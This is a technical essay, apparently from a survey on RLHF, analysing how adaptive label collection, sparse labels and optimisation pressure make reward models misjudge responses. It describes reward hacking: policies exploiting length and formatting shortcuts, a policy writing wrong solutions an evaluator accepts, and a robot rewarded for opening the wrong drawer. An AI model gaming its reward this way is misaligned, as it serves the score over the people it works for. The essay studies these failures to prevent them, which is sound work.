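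Ignorability concerns the evidence in a single record. It does not guarantee that estimates would average out to the truth if the developer repeated the whole collection many times. For inferences about repeated collection, Rubin also requires the data to be "observed at random", meaning roughly that the observed values did not affect which data were observed. Adaptive collection violates this condition by design, because earlier labels determine what is labelled next.

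### Two styles and one early label each

In a simple example, two response styles both have a true reward of zero. An annotator scores one response in each style, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the developer then collects more labels only for the style that scored higher. The higher score averages $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, and the lower averages −0.56. After nine more labels, the leading style's estimate averages 0.06, and it approaches zero as more labels are added. The other style gets no more labels, so its estimate stays at −0.56 on average.

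The outcome depends on which style gets the extra labels. These are the average estimates after many of them:

| What the developer labels after the first scores | Leading style | Trailing style |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| Only the leading style | 0 | −0.56 |
| Only the trailing style | +0.56 | 0 |
| Both styles | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed dataset, both overestimates and underestimates remain. Collecting more labels for high-scoring responses corrects the overestimates but not the underestimates. A policy can exploit a style that the reward model overrates, whereas it simply uses an underrated style too little. Collecting labels this way therefore risks missing good responses more than it risks exploitation. If B were really half a point better than A, it would still score lower 36% of the time after one label each, and a developer who then labelled only A would never learn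 that B was better.

A developer who concentrates on failures, sending low-scoring responses back for more labels, will correct undeserved low scores but leave undeserved high ones in place. An optimiser will tend to select the responses with those undeserved high scores.

Collecting more labels before picking a leader reduces the average error for the abandoned style but doesn't eliminate it. With 25 initial labels on each style, the error is still −0.11.

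### The hot stove effect

The organisation theorists Denrell and March (2001) described this asymmetry long before RLHF existed. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, they called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. They argued that repeating whatever has succeeded creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. Slower or less precise adaptation reduces this bias but also prolongs the use of options that really are bad.

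The disfavoured option does not have to be abandoned completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner takes $k$ samples of an option, then $h$ more if their average is above a threshold and only $l$ more if it is not. With the threshold at the true mean and normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected error of the final average is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}.$$

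For $k=2$, $h=10$, $l=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the expected error is −0.14, and about 59% of the final averages are too low. If the true mean is zero and the first two samples average +1, ten more samples bring the expected average down to 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more sample brings it up to only −0.67. The error grows in proportion to the noise, so it should be larger for styles on which annotators disagree strongly than for styles on which they mostly agree.

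*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, if the rule for choosing what to sample next meets two conditions, no option's average is too high in expectation, and it is too low whenever the option's number of samples depends on its own results. The first condition is that a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen, other things being equal. The second is that when an option is not chosen, its results do not affect which of the others is. In the paper's smallest example, two options each get one yes-or-no label, and a third label goes to the leader. If each option truly pleases half of the annotators, its measured approval rate is 43.75% in expectation.

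They also simulated five options with different true means, using four standard selection rules and 100 samples per trial. At least three of the five averages were too low in 59% to 74% of trials, depending on the rule. Independent errors that were equally likely in either direction would give 50%. How long the bias lasts depends on whether the rule returns to options that look bad. Under a greedy rule, which always samples the current leader, the bias was still about −0.2 after 1,000 samples. It had almost disappeared after a long run under a rule that picked an option at random one time in ten.

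Nie and colleagues tested ways to correct the bias afterwards. One method takes two samples at each step, gives the selection rule only one of them, and estimates from the other. This removes the bias but uses only half the data for the estimate, and mean squared error in their short runs was between 1% and 35% higher than with no correction. Another of their methods conditions the likelihood on the sequence of selections. It removed most of the bias and usually cut the error substantially, but it requires knowing the selection rule and adding random noise to the selections during data collection.

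Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, consider the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners. The negative bias holds when the option and the stopping time are both fixed in advance, and developers often fix neither. For example, if half of annotators approve of a style and a developer stops labelling at the first approval, the style's recorded approval rate will average 69%. Picking the best-looking option also biases its estimate upwards. Shin and colleagues proved that lil'UCB, a widely studied algorithm for finding the best option, always has an upward bias in the estimate for its final choice, even though its sampling rule alone would bias estimates downwards.

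Both results hold in the two-style example. Before any further labelling, the leading style is overrated by 0.56 on average, but style A's error averages zero over many repetitions because A leads in only half of them. After the developer has labelled more examples of only the leading style, A's error averages −0.28, because its estimate is accurate when it led and 0.56 too low when it trailed. A developer who stops early and deploys the leader could easily still overrate it.

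A Bayesian estimate avoids the average error if its prior matches how the styles' true rewards vary. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1, and each style gets one score with normal noise of the same size. The lower of two styles' scores then averages −0.80, while the true reward of the style that received it averages −0.40. Bayes' rule halves each score, which gives the right answer on average. Denrell proves that this works for any rule that bases further sampling on the learner's earlier belief. He also proves that, with normal distributions, more than half of such learners end up below the prior average if high early beliefs lead to more sampling. This happens because learners who start low collect too little evidence to recover, while some of those who start high collect enough to come down. A penalty on large weights shrinks a reward model's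 estimates in a similar way, but its strength would have to match how much the styles really vary.

### Comparisons instead of scores

The example gives each style its own numerical score, but preference labels only provide information about the difference in score between two responses. Overrating A relative to B is therefore the same error as underrating B relative to A, and which errors later labels can correct depends on what annotators compare the leader with.

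If later comparisons pair A with a standard answer that was also compared with B, A's position relative to that answer becomes accurate, while B's early error remains. But if both responses in every later pair are in style A, the early gap between A and B does not change, however many labels follow. After ten comparisons between two equally good styles, the leading style will have won 62% of them on average, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5.

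With comparisons, then, following high scores protects against exploitation only while annotators keep comparing high-scoring responses with other kinds of response.

### Labelling what the reward model is unsure about

Uncertainty-based selection does not follow high scores directly, so the direction of its error needs a separate argument. Shin and colleagues give an exact formula. If $\hat\mu$ is an option's average and $N$ the number of times it was sampled, then

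$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

A rule for choosing what to label next causes no bias if responses that earlier labels overrated by chance get as many new labels as those they underrated. Choosing by uncertainty meets this condition when annotators give direct scores and the model is linear with noise of known size, because the uncertainty about a response then depends on which responses annotators have scored, not on the scores they gave.

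Comparisons behave differently. In the linear version of the Bradley-Terry model that Liu and colleagues use, a reward is a weighted sum of features, and a comparison contributes

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. Here $p$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.018 for a pair that the model separates by four points. Rules that maximise information therefore favour pairs that look close, as do rules that choose the pair with the least predictable verdict.

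This preference leaves errors in both directions. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, and the developer collects five labels, stops if they split 5–0 or 4–1 either way, and otherwise collects many more. Further labels correct the estimate if the first five happen to make the pair look closer than it is, but collection stops if they exaggerate the gap. The better response's recorded win rate therefore averages 65%, which overrates it relative to the other. In about 9% of cases, though, the first five labels favour the worse response by at least four to one, and the developer collects no more. This preference protects less against overestimates than following high scores does.

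The worst case is a region where the reward model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. The toy reward model that adds 0.5 points per hundred words scores a wrong answer of 2,000 words seven points higher than a correct one of 200. A rule that selects pairs with unpredictable verdicts would almost never choose that pair, because the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the correct answer is about one in 1,100. Ranking pairs by Fisher information about the weight on length would not prioritise it either, because its value is 0.29, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary comparison between correct answers of 50 and 200 words.

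Choosing the pair with the most uncertain reward *gap* would work better at first. The difference in length is twelve times as large in the extreme pair, so uncertainty about the weight on length contributes 144 times as much variance. This advantage disappears as labels accumulate. Once ordinary comparisons have fixed the weight to within 0.02 points per hundred words, the model's estimate for the extra 1,800 words is 9 points, give or take 0.36. If people dislike very long answers, the true value is negative, and the margin is narrow because the model assumes that reward stays linear in length. More labels on short answers narrow the margin further without testing that assumption.

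A mistake like this would overestimate the reward in a region with few labels, and a policy can exploit that. Labelling the policy's own responses could catch the mistake as soon as the policy began writing 2,000-word answers, provided that some pairs compared them with shorter ones. Uncertainty-based selection would catch it only if the uncertainty estimate allowed for the reward having a different shape from the one assumed. Liu and colleagues regard valid inference from adaptively collected comparisons as a largely open problem when prompts are uneven and annotators differ, so developers have no ready-made estimate that is known to be safe.

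### When the policy stops producing alternatives

In on-policy labelling, annotators compare responses that the policy generates, and their labels then determine how the policy changes. Liu and colleagues liken the resulting shift in responses to the feedback loops that statisticians study in adaptive data analysis. How quickly such a loop corrects a mistake depends on how strongly training updates the policy.

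In the earlier example, two styles are equally good and the reference policy uses them equally often. If early labels leave B underrated by 0.56 points relative to A, the KL-penalised solution multiplies B's odds by $e^{-0.56/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the policy still uses B 36% of the time, and 10,000 new pairs would include about 4,600 mixed pairs (one answer in each style), enough to correct the error almost completely. With $\beta=0.1$, B's share drops to 0.4% and only about 70 pairs are mixed. An estimate of the gap from 70 verdicts has a standard error of about 0.24 points, just precise enough to begin to show that the gap is wrong. With $\beta=0.05$, the policy uses B less than once in 70,000 answers, and the new batch will probably contain no mixed pairs.

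By then every new label compares one A answer with another, so the error persists even if A is the worse style. Divergence from the reference policy is a weak warning sign, because abandoning a style that made up half of all responses adds at most 0.69 nats to it.

*A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) offers some evidence on how early selection errors carry forward. It simulates recommender systems that ask users which topics they like before recommending items. The synthetic data varied in how far users' liking for a topic determined whether its rating was recorded. As the share of selection determined by liking rose from a quarter to the whole, the mean squared error of a standard method rose from 1.08 to 1.40. Weighting ratings by the inverse of their chance of being observed reduced the error at every level.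 However, the simulation measured how well the system predicted topic ratings, not the effects of repeated rounds of recommendation. Its selection also depended on ratings that were never recorded, so it was not ignorable, which makes the problem more severe than adaptive collection from a complete record.

Random choices eventually removed the bias in Nie and colleagues' simulations, which suggests a way to keep collecting labels that can correct the reward model. A developer could reserve 5% of each batch for pairs with one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy. In the case with $\beta=0.05$, that would be 500 of the 10,000 pairs, and about 250 of them would compare A with B. The standard error of the estimated gap between A and B would be about 0.13 points, small enough to detect an error of 0.56 in a single round.

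## What reward models predict where labels are few

Variance or extrapolation bias can make a reward model misjudge kinds of response that have few labels. Variance arises when the labels leave the model's parameters uncertain, so another sample of the same size would have given noticeably different scores. Extrapolation bias arises when the labels determine the parameters well, but the pattern that fits the labelled responses does not hold elsewhere. Labelling more responses of the kinds already labelled reduces the variance but not the bias.

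### Variance along a direction the labels barely cover

In the linear Bradley-Terry model, where a reward is a weighted sum of features, let $\Lambda$ be the Fisher information from all the labelled pairs together. If the model is correct and labels are plentiful, the estimated weights $\hat w$ scatter around the true ones with a covariance of about $\Lambda^{-1}$. The predicted reward gap between two responses whose features differ by $d$ is $d^{\top}\hat w$, so its variance is

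$$\operatorname{Var}(d^{\top}\hat w) \approx d^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}d, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose the two features are accuracy and polish, scaled so that the answers in a typical labelled pair differ by about one unit on each. Annotators have judged 1,000 pairs, nearly all of them close calls. The more accurate answer was usually also the more polished one, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two differences. Then

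$$\Lambda = 250\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda^{-1} = \frac{1}{47.5}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If one answer is one unit better on both features, the predicted gap has a standard error of 0.065 points. If it is one unit more polished but one unit less accurate, the standard error is 0.28, and if both differences are three units, it is 0.85. The errors are larger when the features conflict because, although both features vary a good deal in the labelled pairs, they rarely vary in opposite directions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models lost accuracy in a similar situation, when two features that had occurred together in training conflicted in the test pairs.

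Four times as many labels of the same kind would halve each of these standard errors. A developer can also use the formula to find which comparisons the labels leave uncertain, before any policy exploits that uncertainty. Nobody can compute $\Lambda$ exactly for a large network, so developers use rougher substitutes, such as the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models.

### Extrapolation bias and the length of answers

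Suppose that the true reward of an answer $L$ hundred words long is $L - L^2/8$. The reward rises from zero for an empty answer to 2 points at 400 words, then falls back to zero at 800. Annotators have compared only answers of up to 200 words, with their lengths spread evenly over that range.

A reward model that is linear in length fits a slope of 0.75 to these labels. Within the labelled range, it ranks every pair correctly and predicts reward gaps to within 0.125 points. At $L=8$, it predicts a gain of 6 points over an empty answer, but the true gain is 0. If annotators compared 800 words with 200, they would choose the longer answer 18% of the time, but the model predicts 99%.

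The variance formula does not account for this, because it assumes the model has the right form. The table shows the predicted gain at 800 words, plus or minus one standard error, for the straight line and for a model that also uses the square of the length.

| Labels on answers of 0–200 words | Straight line | With a squared term |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 7.6 |
| 100,000 | 6 ± 0.07 | 0 ± 0.8 |

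The straight line has little variance and a large bias, and a hundred times as many labels would reduce the variance but not the bias. The model with the squared term has no bias, since it can express the true reward, but with 1,000 labels its predictions at 800 words vary so much that they are almost useless. A developer also couldn't tell from these labels that a squared term was the right choice, because the labels would look the same if the true reward followed the same curve up to 200 words and then levelled off.

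Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the same point for reward models in general in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true reward exactly. With unlimited labels on responses from the initial policy, such a model converges to the parameters that fit those responses best. Once training has changed the policy, other parameters would usually fit its responses better.

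Ackermann and colleagues illustrate how a reward model can lose accuracy as the policy changes. Their example has a policy that picks points in a square, a true reward with many peaks, and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs from the initial policy well. As training moved the policy, the model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then dropped. Four hidden units are far too few to fit a reward with many peaks, so the example shows the mechanism but not how large the effect is in a language model.

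### Why the score follows a shortcut instead of turning neutral

A reward model always returns a number, even for an unfamiliar kind of answer, where a cautious judge might refuse to give a rating or call the comparison a tie. Nothing in the model's training makes that number neutral on unfamiliar text. The score depends on whichever learned features still respond to the text.

Suppose a reward model has learned the score $1.5c + 0.75L$, where $c$ is an internal signal of correctness and $L$ is the answer's length in hundreds of words. On familiar subjects, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar subjects, where the network has no signal to separate them, $c$ is 0 for both. The model compares a correct answer of 200 words with a wrong one of 400. On a familiar subject, the correct answer gains 3 points for correctness and loses 1.5 for length, relative to the wrong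 one. It scores 1.5 points higher overall, and the model predicts an 82% chance that people prefer it. On an unfamiliar subject, only length affects the comparison, so the wrong answer scores 1.5 points higher and the model gives it the same 82% chance.

The two verdicts have equal confidence because confidence depends only on the score gap, not on how many similar pairs annotators have judged. Confidence would drop to 50% only if every feature stopped contributing to the gap. Every text has a length, so length can still contribute in subjects where a signal of correctness fails. If the score remains roughly linear in such a feature, confidence rises with distance from the labelled data.

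Besides length, policies exploit patterns such as markdown formatting, emojis and particular strings of words, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The paper bases this claim on earlier work and does not measure it.

### Accuracy and confidence on shifted text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a reward model's confidence stays high where labels are few. They used an open-source reward model and a set of human comparisons between summaries. They machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original human verdicts. They then measured the model's accuracy and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, they sorted predictions into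 ten bands by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced the model's accuracy much more than translating the source texts did. Guessing would give 50%, so the 6.6-point drop from translating summaries removed almost a third of the model's advantage over chance. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence hardly changed, from about 87% on English summaries to 86% on translated ones.

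In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words at increasing rates. At first, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and calibration was poor. When most of the text was nonsense, confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. Results for the translated summaries resembled those for text with about 15% of its words changed. So overconfidence was worst on altered text that still resembled the training data, which is probably the kind of text a policy produces first as it drifts from its starting point.

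LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling words does not represent any real shift, and that human judgments may no longer hold for heavily scrambled text. Machine translation can also blur the difference that made one summary better. They tested one small reward model on one task, and neither test involved a policy trained to score well on it.

### Responses from newer and optimised policies

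More recent experiments use responses written by other language models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to pick the correct one of two answers. Such judges can be used both for evaluation and as a source of reward. The researchers trained some of them on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, then tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. The judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers with all three base models and all three training methods.

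Judges retrained on answers from the stronger models did better on those answers, which indicates that the choice of training data caused at least part of this drop. The drop alone does not prove this, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. The problem was smaller in the other direction, as judges trained on strong answers did fairly well on weak ones.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) extends the comparison to the trained policy. Its reward models were trained on answers from the policy's own base model (Qwen3-1.7B), a stronger model of the same family, or a weaker model from another family. Every reward model became more accurate on held-out answers from its own source, but those trained on other models' answers did not improve the policy on downstream tasks, so validation accuracy alone did not show which reward models would help. The paper suggests that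 these reward models may have failed because they generalised poorly.

Optimisation can also lead a policy to answers that the evaluator misjudges, even when the evaluator's judgements were useful early in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward comes from an evaluator's replies to questions about each answer. The policy's accuracy improved substantially, then collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the true answer on as few as 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

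A reward does not have to become unreliable as soon as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a calibrated judge against the answer key on all 25,600 answers that a policy produced in each training run. The judge's average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, although its calibration data contained none of that policy's answers. However, a hundred steps is a short run, and questions with an answer key are easier to judge than open-ended ones.

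### How an aggregate score hides a failing subset

The most detailed example of a bad reward with a good test score comes from robotics. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. In most of the remaining attempts, it achieved very little.

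Robometer appeared to be a sound choice. If one picks a success and a failure at random, the chance that the success scores higher is called the AUROC, and for Robometer it was 0.85. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures, however, it was only 0.54, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

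where $\lambda$ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, here 17%. The other failures were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of about 0.91. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues instead rewarded task completion, as recorded by the simulator, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The pattern was similar on a physical robot, where the rate of wrong-drawer failures was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

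Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Light optimisation of the KL-penalised objective makes any outcome that scores above average more common. Wrong-drawer failures therefore increased along with successes, even though they scored slightly lower, and both replaced attempts that had achieved nothing.

Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to design a check, run before training, for whether a known kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would displace. The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them they had made the prediction in advance. In one block-stacking set-up that the check flagged, training raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69%.

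The failure looks like a learned shortcut. When the instruction named the upper drawer instead, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one, so its score tracked whether a drawer opened rather than whether the attempt matched the instruction. Luo and colleagues recommend training such models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object. A shortage of labels is a plausible cause, but their experiments do not establish it because they did not count how many such examples Robometer had learned from.

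In language data, a region with few labels may make up far less than 17% of the test set. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 10% of pairs in a region that supplies one test pair in a thousand. Its held-out accuracy is 74.9%. With 3,000 test pairs, the standard error is 0.8 points and only about three pairs come from that region, so the test would not reveal the problem. If optimisation then moves the policy until half of its pairs fall in the region, accuracy on the policy's own responses is 42.5%, while held-out accuracy is still 74.9%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the mismatch between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the policy's own responses the reward-model generalisation gap.

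### Benchmark scores and the policies that result

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, where it has to pick the better response to each prompt in a fixed set. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with the reward model. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

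Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts and usually one right response among four. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a single language model. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on seven sets of tasks. Best-of-16 selection moves the output at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the original model and can return only responses that model wrote, so the reward models stayed close to familiar text.

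In reinforcement learning, however, Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models and found that the benchmark helped only to identify the poor ones. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies if they came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. When the lineage or the prompts differed, the policies were considerably worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved them at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a good reward model's training recipe on their own policy's base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

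Later benchmarks have not settled the matter. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes, reports rank correlations with downstream results of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The two older benchmarks in its comparison reach at most 0.14. All of these values are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six models were ranked. If there were only six, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

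*R-Align* (2026) reports a more promising result for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts predicted policy quality poorly, but a score that also took the reasoning into account correlated with policy quality at 0.947 on one benchmark. This would be expected if many correct verdicts rest on shortcuts, because shortcuts stop giving correct verdicts once the policy changes.

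Which reward model produces the better policy may also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a reward model trained to reason about its verdicts with an untrained version of the same size. The policy trained against the trained version peaked at a rating of 803, on a scale set by a gold judge, but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained against the untrained version was at 542. In a separate test of checkpoints from one reward model's training, the most accurate checkpoint did not produce the best policy.

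Benchmark accuracy can also understate how useful a reward model is, because it penalises mistakes that do no damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proved that wrong scores hardly affect training, for a limited time, if the initial policy almost never writes the responses that receive them. The guarantee is narrow. With features of unit length and scores that are off by one point, those responses must have an initial probability below about one in a million to guarantee that, for one unit of training time, the policy stays within 1% of where correct scores would have taken it. Each further unit of time divides that limit by 22,000. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a language model.

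Shang and colleagues then designed versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it is likely to harm a particular initial policy. In experiments with three families of language models, these versions usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

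## Why optimisation favours responses the reward model overrates

A reward model that is right on average still tends to overrate the response it scores highest, because an error that raises a response's score also makes an optimiser more likely to pick it. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

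In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, an analyst compares three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the highest expects to gain 0.85 on average and gets nothing. This disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the errors are less likely to change which option is chosen. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported, because of a mistake in a simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one point apart. At two points apart, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.21 on average.

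The size of the overestimate depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If reliability is $h^2$ and the winner scores $S$ points above the average candidate, then the expected overestimate is

$$(1-h^2)\,S,$$

provided that the scores are equally reliable for every candidate and the average candidate's score is right. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a version of this formula for AI systems that propose and test changes to themselves. It also shows that the curse doesn't need several candidates. Suppose a change lowers quality by one point, and a developer who measures its effect with a standard error of one point keeps it only if it seems to help. The change passes 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average.

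### A thousand candidates

Preference labels are spread unevenly, so some of the reward model's scores are much more reliable than others. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 candidate responses whose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 900 of them, many similar responses have been labelled, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Few responses similar to the other 100 have been labelled, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero in both groups.

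| | 900 well-labelled candidates | 100 thinly labelled candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.2 | 2 |
| Reliability | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Highest score, on average | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| True reward of that candidate, on average | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Best-of-n picks a thinly labelled candidate more than 99% of the time. That candidate has a proxy reward of about 5.6 and a true reward of about 1.1, so four fifths of its score is error. Picking the best-scoring well-labelled candidate instead would give a true reward of about 3.1. Even if only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were thinly labelled, best-of-n would still pick one of them about half the time.

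Multiplying each score by its reliability reverses the choice. The thinly labelled favourite drops from 5.6 to 1.1, while the well-labelled one drops only from 3.3 to 3.1 and wins. (If the mean weren't zero, one would multiply each score's distance from the mean by its reliability instead.) Smith and Winkler recommend this Bayesian adjustment. The labels are as scarce as before, but optimisation can't exploit this, because the uncertain scores no longer stand out. In practice, though, someone has to know which scores are unreliable, and a reward model's output doesn't include that information.

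Scarce labels therefore lead to exploitation only when the reward model's errors give some thinly labelled responses high scores. If the model gave every such response the average score of zero, best-of-n would not select any of them. It would miss some good responses, since the best of the 100 has a true reward of about 2.5, but it would also avoid the overrated ones. If the model's errors in this region were centred on −4 instead of zero, the highest thinly labelled score would be about 1.6 and would almost never win. Random errors produce some high scores whenever the region contains enough candidates, and a learned shortcut can produce them systematically.

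A systematic error can make optimisation favour overrated responses even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a treatment can take any value from 0 to 1 and there is plenty of data spread evenly over that range. A straight line fitted to the data predicts the best outcome at exactly 1, where the real outcome is zero. The line can still be very accurate on average, because the range where it is wrong can be very narrow. Randomised data and separate samples for fitting and testing don't remove the problem, because the optimiser still picks the value where the line is wrong.

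In the example of 1,000 candidates, true reward ended up lower than it could have been. It can also fall as optimisation increases. Here are the average rewards of the response that best-of-n picks, if each candidate has a 10% chance of being thinly labelled:

| Candidates ($n$) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
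| 1,000 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

With few candidates, the winner is usually a well-labelled response that really is good. A candidate with a score of 2 has an expected true reward of 1.6. For a candidate with a score of 4, the expected true reward is only 0.9, because well-labelled responses almost never score that high and the candidate is 96% likely to be thinly labelled. As candidates are added, the winner's average true reward stops falling once thinly labelled responses win almost every time, and then slowly rises again.

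Selecting by score can be worse than choosing at random if the scores are least reliable for bad responses. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses normal errors whose spread depends on the true reward. As $n$ grows, the true reward of the selected response tends to the level where errors have the largest spread, even if that level is below average. At very high scores, the spread matters more than the true reward because a large error is a more likely explanation than a modest advantage in quality. For example, if a reward model is least reliable on incoherent text, extreme selection on its score would eventually favour incoherent text. The result applies in the limit of unlimited samples and assumes that true rewards have a fixed minimum and maximum.

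### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues gave the standard measurements of this pattern in 2022, using a gold reward model in place of human judges. They expressed the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that different curves fitted best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

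The initial policy scores zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty) describes the loss that builds up later. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

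The best-of-n formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it predicted gold scores well when tested up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so optimisation could go further before gold scores fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

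The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for individual prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$, the selected response described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model also makes mistakes, and most people would presumably prefer "A sponge" here.

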